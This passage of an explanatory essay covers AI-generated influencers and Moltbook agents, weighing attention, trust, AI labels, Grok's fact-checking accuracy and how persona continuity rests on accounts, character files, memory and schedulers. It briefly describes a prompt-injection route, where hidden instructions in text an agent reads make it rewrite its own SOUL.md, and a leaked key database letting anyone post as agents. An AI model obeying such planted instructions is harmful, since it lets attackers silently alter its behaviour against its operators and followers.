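The last advantage is novelty, which is probably the shortest-lived. Commenters on AI videos often argue about whether the person is real, and a ranking system that rewards comments may treat an accusation as a sign of interest. Janie's first video had more than 100 comments, about 30% of which called the character AI. But viewers learn quickly. In 2025 Moore had run a similar character, Tinsley, whose face and voice changed from one video to the next, yet whether she was real remained a mystery through 28 videos. Janie was much more realistic, but by the second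 day a Reddit thread had gathered evidence that she was AI.

### What AI leaves alone

Viewers have limited time, so if every operator can make videos for almost nothing, each video faces more competition, and the decisions about which ones people see matter more. Platforms make most of those decisions through ranking algorithms, which select and order what appears in a feed. An operator can study an algorithm and guess what it ranks highly, but usually cannot change it.

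Moore planned to reach the large TikTok audience that Alabama's sorority recruitment already drew every August. Other people had spent five years building that audience, and the right hashtags gave Janie a chance of appearing in front of it. TikTok labelled eight of Janie's 20 videos as AI-generated, and Moore saw no effect on their performance.

An account can also gain an audience through someone who already has one. The *Daily Mail* published an article about Janie and established TikTok commentators discussed the persona, while Andreessen supported Truth Terminal. In the model above, an endorsement of this kind is like moving an account from 10 followers to 1,000 in one step, which makes its expected share far higher. AI can write a better request for such help, but someone else still decides whether to give it.

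### Attention among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook offers a test of how much of this depends on human psychology. The site opened on 27 or 28 January 2026, and Meta later bought it. It works much like Reddit, except that AI agents do the posting and people are meant only to watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes the design. Agents post in "submolts", communities each devoted to one topic, and other agents comment on the posts and vote them up or down. The feed can rank posts by score. Agents can also follow one another, and they build up karma, a running total of the approval they have received.

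*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from the first 12 days. Upvotes were distributed much more unequally than posts. The Gini coefficient, where 1 is the maximum inequality, was 0.601 for posts written per account and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Without that 1%, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786, so a few extreme cases do not explain all of the inequality.

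Some of the vote counts look odd. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about seven times the number of agents that De Marzo and colleagues found posting or commenting in the site's busiest week. The extra votes may have come from accounts that didn't post or comment, or scripts may have inflated the count. Price and colleagues could see only vote totals, not who voted. People could also pose as agents, so these figures are more reliable as a description of the site's accounts than of AI.

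Accounts that started posting earlier received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Accounts in the earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes, and those in the next three groups averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. A few very popular accounts raised the first average, but the median account in the earliest group also had 21 upvotes, compared with 1 in the last.

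This comparison doesn't correct for exposure time. An account that joined on the first day had 12 days to collect votes, while one that joined on the last day had a few hours. It is unclear how much this biases the result. De Marzo and colleagues found that most Moltbook posts stop attracting comments within hours, and about two thirds of the accounts that posted in Price's data did so only once. If votes stop as quickly as comments, the extra days added little for those accounts, and exposure time doesn't explain a good part of the gap. That part could still have causes other than cumulative advantage. Price and colleagues mention that early accounts may have had more skilled operators, help from the platform during its quiet launch or fewer rivals.

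Price and colleagues' results suggest that commenting widely on strangers' posts rarely wins an audience. The researchers ranked accounts separately by comments given and comments received, and no account was in the top 20 of both lists. One account wrote 2,480 comments and no posts. Another, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 other accounts while commenting on the posts of only 12. The one exception was eudaemon_0, which received comments from 423 accounts, commented on the posts of 401 and ranked first on a combined measure of influence. The results don't show that replying to one's own followers is useless, because the study collected only direct comments on posts and would have missed an author's replies to its readers further down a thread.

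*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports how agents' follower counts relate to their karma and number of posts, using a sample of 3,050 posts. Karma had a linear correlation of 0.43 with followers and accounted for about 18% of the variation in them. The number of posts had a correlation of 0.25 and accounted for about 6%.

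Ting and colleagues conclude that agents prefer to follow those with a proven record, and treat karma as a sign of trust. That is possible, but a post at the top of the feed would bring its author both karma and followers even if no agent checked a record. Most accounts here are also tiny, so a few very large ones could strongly affect the correlation between karma and followers.

Attention can become extremely concentrated even when the audience is mostly software. On Moltbook, most of the agents' votes went to a few accounts. Models trained on human writing may have picked up human habits, but the site's design is a simpler explanation, because a feed ranked by votes makes popular posts more visible, which brings them more votes. The agents differed clearly from people in one respect. On Reddit, a discussion with twice as many comments has roughly twice as many upvotes, while the relationship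 De Marzo and colleagues found on Moltbook implies only about 1.7 times as many.

### Generated characters and human viewers in 2026

*Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* (Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) examines AI-generated Instagram characters that look like people. The researchers started with 189 profiles, excluded those with fewer than 100,000 followers or suspicious follower activity, and chose the 25 best performers by followers, growth and engagement. The followers were about 85% male, mostly aged 25 to 34, and concentrated in India and Indonesia.

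Engagement was highest for characters that looked like photographs, stayed consistent from post to post and matched their audience's culture. Adding a real person to the picture did not help. Videos did much better than still images, with engagement rates of 118% to 414% for the top videos and 28% to 59% for the top images. Nearly all of the successful videos were made with face-swapping phone apps, which still need footage of somebody moving.

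Lebrecht and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing impressions, the number of times a post appeared on a screen, by the number of followers, so it can exceed 100%. A profile with 200,000 followers and a rate of 414% therefore had 828,000 impressions, many of which must have been repeat views or views by people who did not follow it. The rate measures how widely Instagram distributed a video, not whether anyone enjoyed it. The study also covered only 25 successful profiles, so it cannot show how many unsuccessful characters were just as realistic and consistent.

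Jean Philanthrope was one of several characters that grew much faster in autumn 2026. He is a man in a tweed suit, with a bleached bob and a twirly moustache, who shadow-boxes in front of Paris landmarks. His first video appeared on 17 September and had 6 million views in four days, according to Fortin's *Influenceurs IA* (2026). By 28 September one video had reached 35.7 million views, according to LADbible's *Dark truth behind mysterious influencer Jean Phil who's exploded all over internet* (2026). A week later the account had about 238,000 Instagram followers, according to LADbible's *People are concerned the 'dead internet theory' is finally coming true* (2026).

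Other people did much of the distribution. Hundreds of videos of Jean Philanthrope appeared on accounts unconnected to the original, and an English rival called Archibald Brown soon appeared with the same routine. LADbible noted that many comments under the original videos simply pointed out that they were AI. Toggweiler (2026), in *Das Phänomen Jean Philanthrope ist Abzocke*, says the character existed to promote a memecoin, which would have given the coin's holders a reason to spread the videos.

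Juanito Bravo, a realistic Latin American version of the cartoon character Johnny Bravo, appeared on TikTok at the start of October. By 14 October the account had about 60,000 followers and a video with 20 million views, according to *No one actually likes AI influencers* (Broderick, 2026).

Ryan Broderick, who writes a newsletter about internet culture, doubts that such numbers reflect much affection. Many comments on Juanito Bravo's early videos came from people asking whether he was AI. AI enthusiasts on X presented the account as proof that anyone could do the same and made claims about its earnings that Broderick could not trace to any source. One admitted in a since-deleted post that he had written about Juanito Bravo only to earn money from X's payments to popular users. On this view, much of the traffic came from curiosity and from people who profited by talking about the account.

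The ratio of views to followers gives this objection some support.

| Character | Followers | Views of one successful video | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janie | 1,300 | Almost 100,000 | About 77 |
| Jean Philanthrope | 238,000 | 35.7 million | 150 |
| Juanito Bravo | 60,000 | 20 million | 333 |

Most people who saw these videos evidently did not want more of them enough to follow the account. But low rates of following are normal when an algorithm shows a video to millions of strangers, and a human comedian with one viral clip might do no better. People can also be curious about a video and like it. Moore reports that Janie's viewers became more involved in the story after they worked out that it was AI. Broderick is probably right about the first burst of attention, but that doesn't settle how many of the curious viewers stayed.

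### Why follower counts mislead

A follower count adds up decisions that people made at different times and for different reasons. Some people followed to settle an argument about whether the character was real, and others because they expected a coin's price to rise. Following takes little effort, and people who lose interest seldom unfollow, so the count can stay high long after the audience has gone. In an extreme example, De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents on Moltbook peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Many of the followers that agents gained there in February must now be inactive.

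Nor does one follower always stand for one person. Companies sell fake followers, and a single operator can run dozens of agents.

Feeds have also weakened the link between following an account and seeing its posts. When an algorithm picks most of what people watch, a persona with few followers can reach millions of people, as Juanito Bravo did, while one with millions of followers, like Lu do Magalu, may reach hardly any of them. A persona's record view count is no better than its follower count as a measure of its audience, because it reflects the one time the algorithm promoted it most widely. The views an ordinary post gets a month after the excitement has died down would be more useful, because most of those viewers have seen the character before and are choosing to watch again.

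## Why people trust a persona they know or suspect is artificial

Many people who watch or follow a persona would never act on its advice. Those who do trust it usually feel that they know the character or have seen it be right often enough to expect it to be right again. Learning that the character is artificial weakens the feeling of closeness less than one might expect. It should weaken trust based on the persona's track record more, because an operator can replace the software behind a name overnight.

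### Feeling close to a character

In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television hosts spoke to the camera as if to a friend, and how regular viewers came to feel that they knew the hosts. They called this "intimacy at a distance" and called such a performer a "persona". Later researchers distinguish a parasocial interaction, the feeling of contact during a single programme or post, from a parasocial relationship, which lasts across many. Viewers in 1956 had never met the host and knew only a performance. An artificial character can also offer a performance, so it differs less from a television host than it first seems to.

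People also treat machines socially without meaning to. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), reviewed experiments with desktop computers. In one, participants rated the performance of a computer they had worked with more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a different machine, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. In another, participants did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for one that had not. People in such experiments generally denied that they would be polite to a machine. Nass and Moon argued that cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits before people consider what they are dealing with. A persona with a face, a voice and a life story supplies many more of these cues than a desktop computer did.

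Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston in which participants knew that an influencer was AI-generated. They still responded according to whether they liked the character, trusted it and felt that it understood them. Those who felt a stronger parasocial connection were more willing to buy what it promoted. The researchers measured immediate reactions to one endorsement. The connection may not have caused the willingness to buy, because someone who already likes a product may warm to whoever advertises it.

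Models can easily write as though they feel close to someone. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) examines the comments on 4,434 posts on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, for affection towards the post's author, claims of similar experience and requests for a reply. At least one of these appeared under 40% to 77% of the posts, depending on the detection method. Agents were more likely to rejoin the discussion under their own post when the comments included such language. The paper describes this as a pattern in text and doesn't claim that the agents feel attached to one another. Likewise, a warm reply to a human follower doesn't establish that the persona feels attached to them.

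### Comparisons with human influencers

Most research on trust in artificial personas comes from marketing, where experimenters show people an endorsement from a human or a virtual influencer and ask what they think of it. *Is the Virtual Less Authentic?*, a Hungarian review of 73 studies published between 2020 and 2025, concludes that human influencers are more credible in some circumstances and virtual ones in others.

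In *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, Barari, Eisend and Jain (2025) combined the results of 135 experiments on influencers and other kinds of endorsement to estimate overall effects, and concluded that human influencers are more effective than virtual ones. However, the paper's appendix lists individual studies that favoured human influencers, others that favoured virtual ones and others that found no difference.

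Two meta-analyses by another team suggest that part of the disagreement comes from what experimenters measure. *Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025) covered 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found that virtual influencers were generally less persuasive, especially in how people perceived them and felt about them. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) used 46 experiments and again found less favourable attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages, but no difference in what people intended to do or did. It seems people can like an artificial persona less and still follow its recommendation. That is plausible for a cheap lipstick, where the product matters more than the person promoting it, but it may not hold for medical advice or an investment.

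Chu and colleagues found that virtual influencers were at a disadvantage when their follower count was low or hidden, but that this disadvantage became negligible when the count was high. A large following may therefore earn an artificial persona some trust as well as exposure, which would add to the cumulative advantage described earlier. Shailendra Pratap Jain, one of the researchers behind the 135-experiment analysis, explains in the Foster School of Business's *Are Influencers Effective Marketers?* that a large following signals status but also leads people to suspect that a sponsor wrote the script.

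*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 64,545 participants, tested whether follower size changed how strongly qualities such as credibility and human-likeness were linked to the intention to buy. It reports that follower size had no significant effect on that intention, which seems to contradict the finding on follower counts. Both results may be right, because the meta-analysis looked only at virtual influencers, and a large following could close their gap with human influencers without changing those links.

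Nearly all of this evidence concerns brief encounters. Jain says almost nothing is known about how influencer marketing affects loyalty over years, and a parasocial relationship can take that long to develop. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a new character like Janie than to Miquela, whose followers have had ten years to grow attached.

### What an AI label changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing that content is artificial by changing only its label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert,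 and gave the rest no information about the author.

On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this effect by about one point compared with the human label, which could be due to chance, and made practically no difference compared with no label. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. However, the experiment was too small to detect a very small effect reliably, and older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can assess without caring who wrote them.

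Most posts by popular personas contain no argument of this kind, and a label seems to matter more when people value a post because of who made it. Carney, Riveros and Tully (*Made with AI*, 2024) studied TikTok before and after it began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content, and also ran experiments. According to a newsletter summary, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, they analysed 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts and found that disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%. Participants in the experiments felt 14.5% less connected to creators who disclosed AI use and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort.

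Carney and colleagues attribute the fall in engagement to this weaker connection, after ruling out doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI. Engagement fell less when the disclosure suggested that the creator had worked hard. This supports the earlier point from Bourdieu that people feel they owe less for something that took no effort to give. The size of the fall also helps explain why Moore saw no effect from TikTok's labels on Janie's videos, since views vary so much between videos that a 7% drop would not be noticeable.

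Sørensen reports that experiments at Copenhagen Business School also found lower engagement with posts labelled as AI-made, with the strongest effect for emotional posts. A persona that comforts people or describes its struggles should therefore lose more engagement from a label than one that explains tax rules. But most of this research concerns creators whom followers believe to be human, whereas Neuro-sama's viewers came to watch an AI and would learn nothing new from a label.

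An AI label can also mislead people about the content. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which participants rated the credibility of eight science posts, some true and some false. They found true posts less credible and false posts more credible when a red warning labeled them as AI-generated. This is only one experiment with eight posts, but it suggests that even people who notice and believe a label may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

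### An AI that answers for someone else

In 2024 the Chinese social media platform Weibo offered its top influencers an AI agent that uses their accounts to reply to comments. Influencers could switch the agent on, but could not choose whom it answered or approve its replies before they appeared. Every reply carried an "AI Agent" tag. Yang Gao and three colleagues studied 225 influencers who activated the agent that summer, and published the results in *Information Systems Research* as *When Influencers Delegate Replies* (Levitt, 2026, *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*).

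The researchers compared users who had received an AI reply with users who had commented on the same posts but received none. They measured how each group's commenting on the influencer's posts changed afterwards, then subtracted the second group's change from the first's. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in the influencer's popularity.

Receiving an AI reply made people comment more on later posts. The average user in the sample commented on 0.29 posts a day, and a reply raised this by about 0.11, or more than a third. The effect faded after around two weeks. In a separate survey of 300 people, 83% said that a reply with this tag came entirely from AI with little or no involvement from the influencer. Followers therefore probably did not mistake the replies for the influencer's own. Gao's explanation for the extra comments is that followers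 "still feel the human touch".

The AI replies worked best when they addressed the comment, sounded like the influencer and arrived promptly, though Gao adds that an instant reply looks mechanical. They had more effect on loyal followers, and less effect when the influencer advertised heavily or posted about technology. If the influencer had already replied to someone under the same post, the AI replies had no detectable effect.

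Each reply also had more effect when the post had fewer AI replies, and the agent answered only about 5% of comments. Gao thinks an influencer whose AI answered everyone would look desperate. An agent can reply at all hours for almost nothing, but this advantage is limited because answering every comment may make each reply less effective.

The study has important limits. The researchers did not randomly choose who received a reply, although none of the user or comment characteristics they checked predicted who got one. They compared an AI reply with no reply, not with a reply from the influencer. Commenting more is also very different from trusting someone with money or a difficult decision.

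Each influencer was a real person who had already built a relationship with their followers, and the agent could draw on that. Instagram users were far less welcoming to Meta's AI profiles, which, according to the Social Science Research Council, came with invented life stories. A new artificial persona has to earn goodwill before its automated replies can benefit from it.

### Trust based on a track record

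A follower who feels no affection for a persona may still trust it because it has usually been right. *I don't trust them* (2024), a study of how people judge fact-checking organisations, quotes a participant who trusted one because of its "long history and extensive track record". Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs given new evidence, shows how much trust a record of a given length deserves.

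Suppose a persona posts factual claims that readers can check later. A careful persona is right 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. A new reader thinks the two types are equally likely, so the odds that the persona is careful start at 1 to 1. Each correct post multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and each error multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth.

| What the reader has seen | Odds that the persona is careful | Probability that it is careful | Chance that its next post is right |
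|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% | 82.5% |
| Ten correct posts | 21 to 1 | 95% | 94% |
| Ten correct posts, then one error | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 89.5% |
| The same, then six more correct posts | 22 to 1 | 96% | 94% |

One error cancels out nearly six correct posts because a careful persona rarely makes errors, while even a careless one is usually right. The last column changes less because the reader expected most posts to be correct from the start. After the error, a reader would have good reason to doubt that the persona is careful, but could still expect about a 90% chance that its next post is right.

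*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much money a seller's good record is worth. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots on the site, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new names created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they saw the established name. Since the same dealer was selling equivalent goods, buyers were paying extra for the record attached to the name. That is also why some people will buy an account that someone else built up.

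A smaller experiment in the same study compared new sellers with and without negative ratings. One or two complaints did not detectably change what buyers would pay, although Bayes' rule suggests they should have mattered. Buyers may already have expected little from a newcomer, or may not have read the ratings closely. Audiences may be just as slow to react when a persona makes a mistake.

### Why an AI persona's record is weaker evidence

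The calculation holds only if whoever earned the record is still producing the posts. People's habits usually change slowly, but an operator can replace a model in an afternoon and keep the same name, face and history. Suppose that after ten correct posts the reader sees a 10% chance that the operator has just switched to a new model, which is equally likely to be careful or careless. The odds that the persona is careful then fall from 21 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A longer record from before the possible switch would help only a little, because even certainty that the old model was careful could not raise the odds above 19 to 1.

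The operator may also change how closely anyone checks the posts. If Ayrey stopped choosing among Truth Terminal's drafts and let the model post directly, the account's earlier posts would be a poor guide to the new ones, even with the same model.

Correct answers are weaker evidence that a persona is careful when the questions are easy. If a careful persona gets 99% of easy questions right and a careless one gets 97%, ten correct answers raise the odds that the persona is careful from 1 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. It would take around 150 to reach 21 to 1. Even then, the reader would know only that the persona was careful with easy questions. A person who handles simple questions well can often tell roughly when a harder one is beyond them, but a model may answer both with equal confidence.

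AI makes careless personas cheap to create, so a reader should not assume that half of all personas are careful. If careless personas outnumber careful ones by 20 to 1, one that gets ten posts right is still only about as likely to be careful as careless. An operator who launched 100 careless personas could expect about three to get their first ten posts right by luck, and might promote only those three.

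### Grok as a trusted public account

Many people on X treat Grok, an AI account, as an authority. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform was a question about whether a post was true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI account on X, between February and September 2025.

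Grok's verdicts agreed with those of professional fact-checkers about 54% of the time. The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so 64% is a fairer target for Grok than 100%. Versions of Grok that developers can use in their own software agreed with the professionals more often than the public account did, so someone impressed by one version could be misled about another with the same name.

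Users may also form their opinion of Grok from good answers to easy questions before they ask harder ones, such as whether a disputed war report is true. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. In about 37% of the prompts, users asked for general information, such as what a film was about, and in 18% they asked Grok to check a claim.

Many users may have had even less evidence by which to judge Grok. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of its replies, 77% of users appeared only once. Some of these people must have asked Grok other questions that the sample missed, but others probably trusted it without much experience of their own. They could not have learned much from other people's exchanges either, because few replies reached anyone beyond the person who had asked.

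*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok to check and that Grok had judged either true or false. Grok called 51.4% of them true, and the typical survey respondent expected between 45% and 54%. People therefore have a good idea of how often Grok confirms a post, but this doesn't show whether it confirms the right ones.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a 2024 study, tested another AI fact-checker. The model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people did. One reason was that the model labelled some true headlines false, and participants then believed those headlines less.

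In the experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), chatbots that labelled headlines correctly raised trust in true news and lowered it in false news, among both liberals and conservatives. Together, the two studies suggest that people often accept an AI's verdict whether or not it is right, so the benefit to them depends on how accurate the AI is.

Grok's name also affects how people react to its fact-checks, regardless of their accuracy. When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Some people seem to trust or distrust Grok because of the politics they associate with it, so greater accuracy might do little to change their minds.

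## What keeps a persona the same over time

It is hard to verify that whoever earned a persona's track record is still behind it, partly because a language model keeps nothing from one run to the next. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and later conversations don't change them. During a run, the model can use only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. When the run ends, that text is lost unless other software has saved it. For a persona to greet a follower by a name it was given the day before, software must have saved the name and put it back in the context window.

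A persona's continuity has to come from outside the model. It usually comes from the account, a written description of the character, saved memories, a schedule that starts the agent, and an operator who keeps everything running. Any of these can fail while the others keep working.

### The account

For most followers, the account is the persona's whole identity, and they accept any post under the right name as genuine. On Moltbook, accounts were poorly protected. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. It contained about 1.5 million API keys, which are passwords for software. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent without its model, character or memories.

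A persona that loses its account keeps its character but has to rebuild its audience. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes Tom, an AI agent that wrote Wikipedia articles until the site's editors asked who was behind it and then blocked it. Tom kept writing on a blog, where it complained that it could no longer answer the editors. It wrote in the same manner there, but its editing history and any standing it had with other editors stayed on Wikipedia.

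An account can also outlast everything else that keeps a persona the same. An operator who lost all the persona's files could rebuild a fair imitation from its old posts, which publicly show its style and opinions.

Other accounts can make false claims about a persona without stealing its login. In February 2026 a Moltbook agent called SHAKEAI claimed that eudaemon_0, one of the site's most influential agents, had merged with it. According to Lewis, eudaemon_0 denied this six minutes later and advised readers to "check the author field before you trust the content". This check works as long as nobody has stolen the account's key.

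### The character file

OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran many of Moltbook's agents, keeps a description of the agent's character in a plain text file called SOUL.md and loads it whenever it activates the agent. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has short directions on opinions, privacy and tone, and a passage on continuity that begins "Each session, you wake up fresh." The agent may rewrite the file but should tell its user. OpenClaw advises operators to keep SOUL.md for voice and style and put operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. A persona's manner and its rules of conduct can therefore change independently.

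A few hundred words of description can keep a persona quite steady. *AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) studied 1,007 agents that post pictures to a network of their own. Each had a description of 100 to 300 words at the top of its context and no memory from one session to the next. Shin measured whether an agent's pictures later became more like those of the agents it dealt with than like those of randomly chosen agents. The average difference in similarity was 0.0011, indistinguishable from zero. The agents therefore did not copy their contacts, but their styles may still have changed, because a style that drifted in a random direction would also score about zero.

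Text personas on Moltbook were less steady. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile. Li found that accounts there did not develop the consistent topics or style that human users usually do. A likely reason for the difference is that a description such as "grainy black-and-white street photography" specifies how every picture should look, whereas "curious and a little sarcastic" doesn't specify what to post about.

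If the character file disappears, the model falls back on its default manner. Old posts in the context window would partly restore the persona, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. Tampering is harder to notice than loss. Lewis points out that an attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads to make it rewrite its own SOUL.md. The persona would then change without anyone logging in or changing a password.

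### Memory files

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model remembers only what the software saves to disk, with "no hidden state". Lasting facts and decisions go into a file called MEMORY.md, which loads at the start of each session. Daily notes go into dated files. After a reset, today's and yesterday's notes load automatically, and the agent has to search for older ones. If MEMORY.md grows too long, the complete file stays on disk but the model sees a shortened copy. A persona can therefore act as though it never made a promise that is still on file.

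The software also selects which information to keep. Before OpenClaw summarises a long conversation to save space, it prompts the agent to write down anything important. A background process called dreaming later scores the notes and moves some into MEMORY.md. These choices gradually shape the character. Ronin, a Moltbook agent that Lewis studied, wrote of such summaries that "you're deciding which memories define you". This accurately describes the software, whether or not Ronin understood how it works.

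eudaemon_0 shows how a persona can acquire new habits. It picked up religious vocabulary from AI-Noon, an agent belonging to a Muslim household in Singapore. One of the terms was *isnād*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet. eudaemon_0 applied it to the problem of checking where software and memories come from, and was still using it a week later. Lewis infers that the agent must have stored the idea in its memory files or reread it in its own posts. It could also have met the word again in its feed, since other agents mentioned it in more than 4,600 posts and comments.

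A persona that loses its memory files keeps its name, voice and followers but forgets people and commitments. Casual readers might never notice, but a follower who had talked with it for months probably would. If someone copies the files, two agents could load the same character and memories at the same time, and based on the files alone, each would have an equally good claim to be the original. Followers would keep treating whichever one held the account as the real one.

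### Void, a Bluesky agent with a lasting memory

Cameron Pfiffer administers Void, an agent on the social network Bluesky whose designers built it around stored memory. In June 2025, Void described itself in *a digital person for bluesky* (Void, 2025) as having a single open-ended directive, "to exist", and as running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The model runs within Letta, a software framework for agents that keep memories.

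*Void's Memory System Analysis*, a set of notes by another developer, describes three blocks of text that are always present in Void's memory. One describes the mood of the network, one holds Void's developing personality and one contains general knowledge about the people it meets. Void also has a separate block for each user, which the software attaches when that person writes to it and detaches when the conversation ends. The repository of Void's code, *a digital person for bluesky*, adds a searchable database of every past conversation, an archive for longer reflections and a routine that periodically turns recent experience into journal entries.

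This design makes it fairly easy to work out what each failure would do:

| What fails | What survives |
|---|---|
| One user's block | Void's manner and its memory of everyone else; that person becomes a stranger until the software searches old conversations |
| The personality block | Its knowledge of people, probably in something closer to Gemini's ordinary voice |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All the stored text, which another model could read |
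| The Bluesky login | Character and memories, without the audience |
| The administrator | Everything, until something breaks or a bill falls due |

In *Technical Analysis of the Void Entity*, Void locates its identity in its memory: "The model is the engine, but the memory is the self." This fairly describes how Letta works, but it isn't independent evidence, because a model wrote it after reading stored text about Void, in a system designed around the same idea. A better test would be to change the model, keep the memory, and ask the people who talk to Void most often whether they noticed.

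Stored text can preserve the AI persona Void's information about someone and a description of how Void should sound, but the underlying model determines how well Void follows that description, which jokes it attempts and what it refuses to discuss.

### Scheduled wake-ups

An agent with intact files still does nothing until something starts it. OpenClaw uses a timer called the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the timer goes off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of login, and prompts the model to follow a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. The operator can change the interval or switch the timer off.

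On Moltbook, much of the checklist came from the platform. Each agent fetched a new copy from Moltbook's server and followed it step by step, so the site's owners could change how thousands of personas behaved without editing their character files. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to these instructions in 40 days. A redesign in early March halved daily posts. Advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist.

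Frequent wake-ups are expensive. If each run includes the full conversation history, the model processes about 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per run, which adds up to 4.8 million a day at 48 runs. Starting a fresh session each time reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per run. Another setting loads only the checklist, omitting SOUL.md, the character file, and the other workspace files. The operator can also assign a cheaper model to scheduled runs. These savings make sense for checking an inbox. If an operator used them for public posting, a different model would write the persona's scheduled posts without the character file, while the usual model wrote its replies.

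If the timer fails, the persona stops posting, but it can resume months later exactly where it left off. Followers can't tell a broken timer from a decision to stop, and they may have stopped reading before the persona resumes.

### The operator

All of this depends on the operator's money and upkeep. In a post that Lewis quotes, Ronin complained after hitting a usage limit that "your human's bank account is the hard constraint on your cognition". The troubleshooting notes for Void in *a digital person for bluesky* cover rejected passwords, missing permissions on X, tools that fail to register and errors that appear when Letta changes its software. Several of these problems could stop Void from posting, though none involves its character.

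Some operators also do editorial work that isn't recorded in any file. Ayrey helps keep Truth Terminal in character by selecting drafts. A new operator with the same files but a different sense of humour would gradually produce a different persona.

Most operators lose interest. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 Moltbook agents that had acted at least five times did nothing in the last two days of the 40-day study. That figure includes agents that had only paused for three days, but the collapse in the site's activity, mentioned earlier, suggests that most of them had stopped permanently. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted only 3,479 accounts posting in the 15 days from 19 April, against Li's 55,932 in the first two weeks. Many of the missing agents' files must still be on somebody's computer, so the agents could start posting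 again, but nobody has a reason to switch them on.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and plotting against humanity. Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to find out how much of this the agents did on their own. The count of 1.5 million registered agents was misleading. A leaked database showed that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each, and fewer than 4% of the agents posted anything in the first two weeks.

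Accounts with different names sometimes had the same operator. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a single script ran all four accounts.

To separate scheduled posts from prompted ones, Li used the heartbeat. An agent that follows a timer should post at even intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post will do so whenever they feel like it. The coefficient of variation measures this:

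coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

If an agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart, the mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.02. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 22.5 hours, the mean is 6 hours, the standard deviation is about 9.5 hours and the coefficient is about 1.6. The second pattern looks like somebody who played with an agent for an evening and came back the next day.

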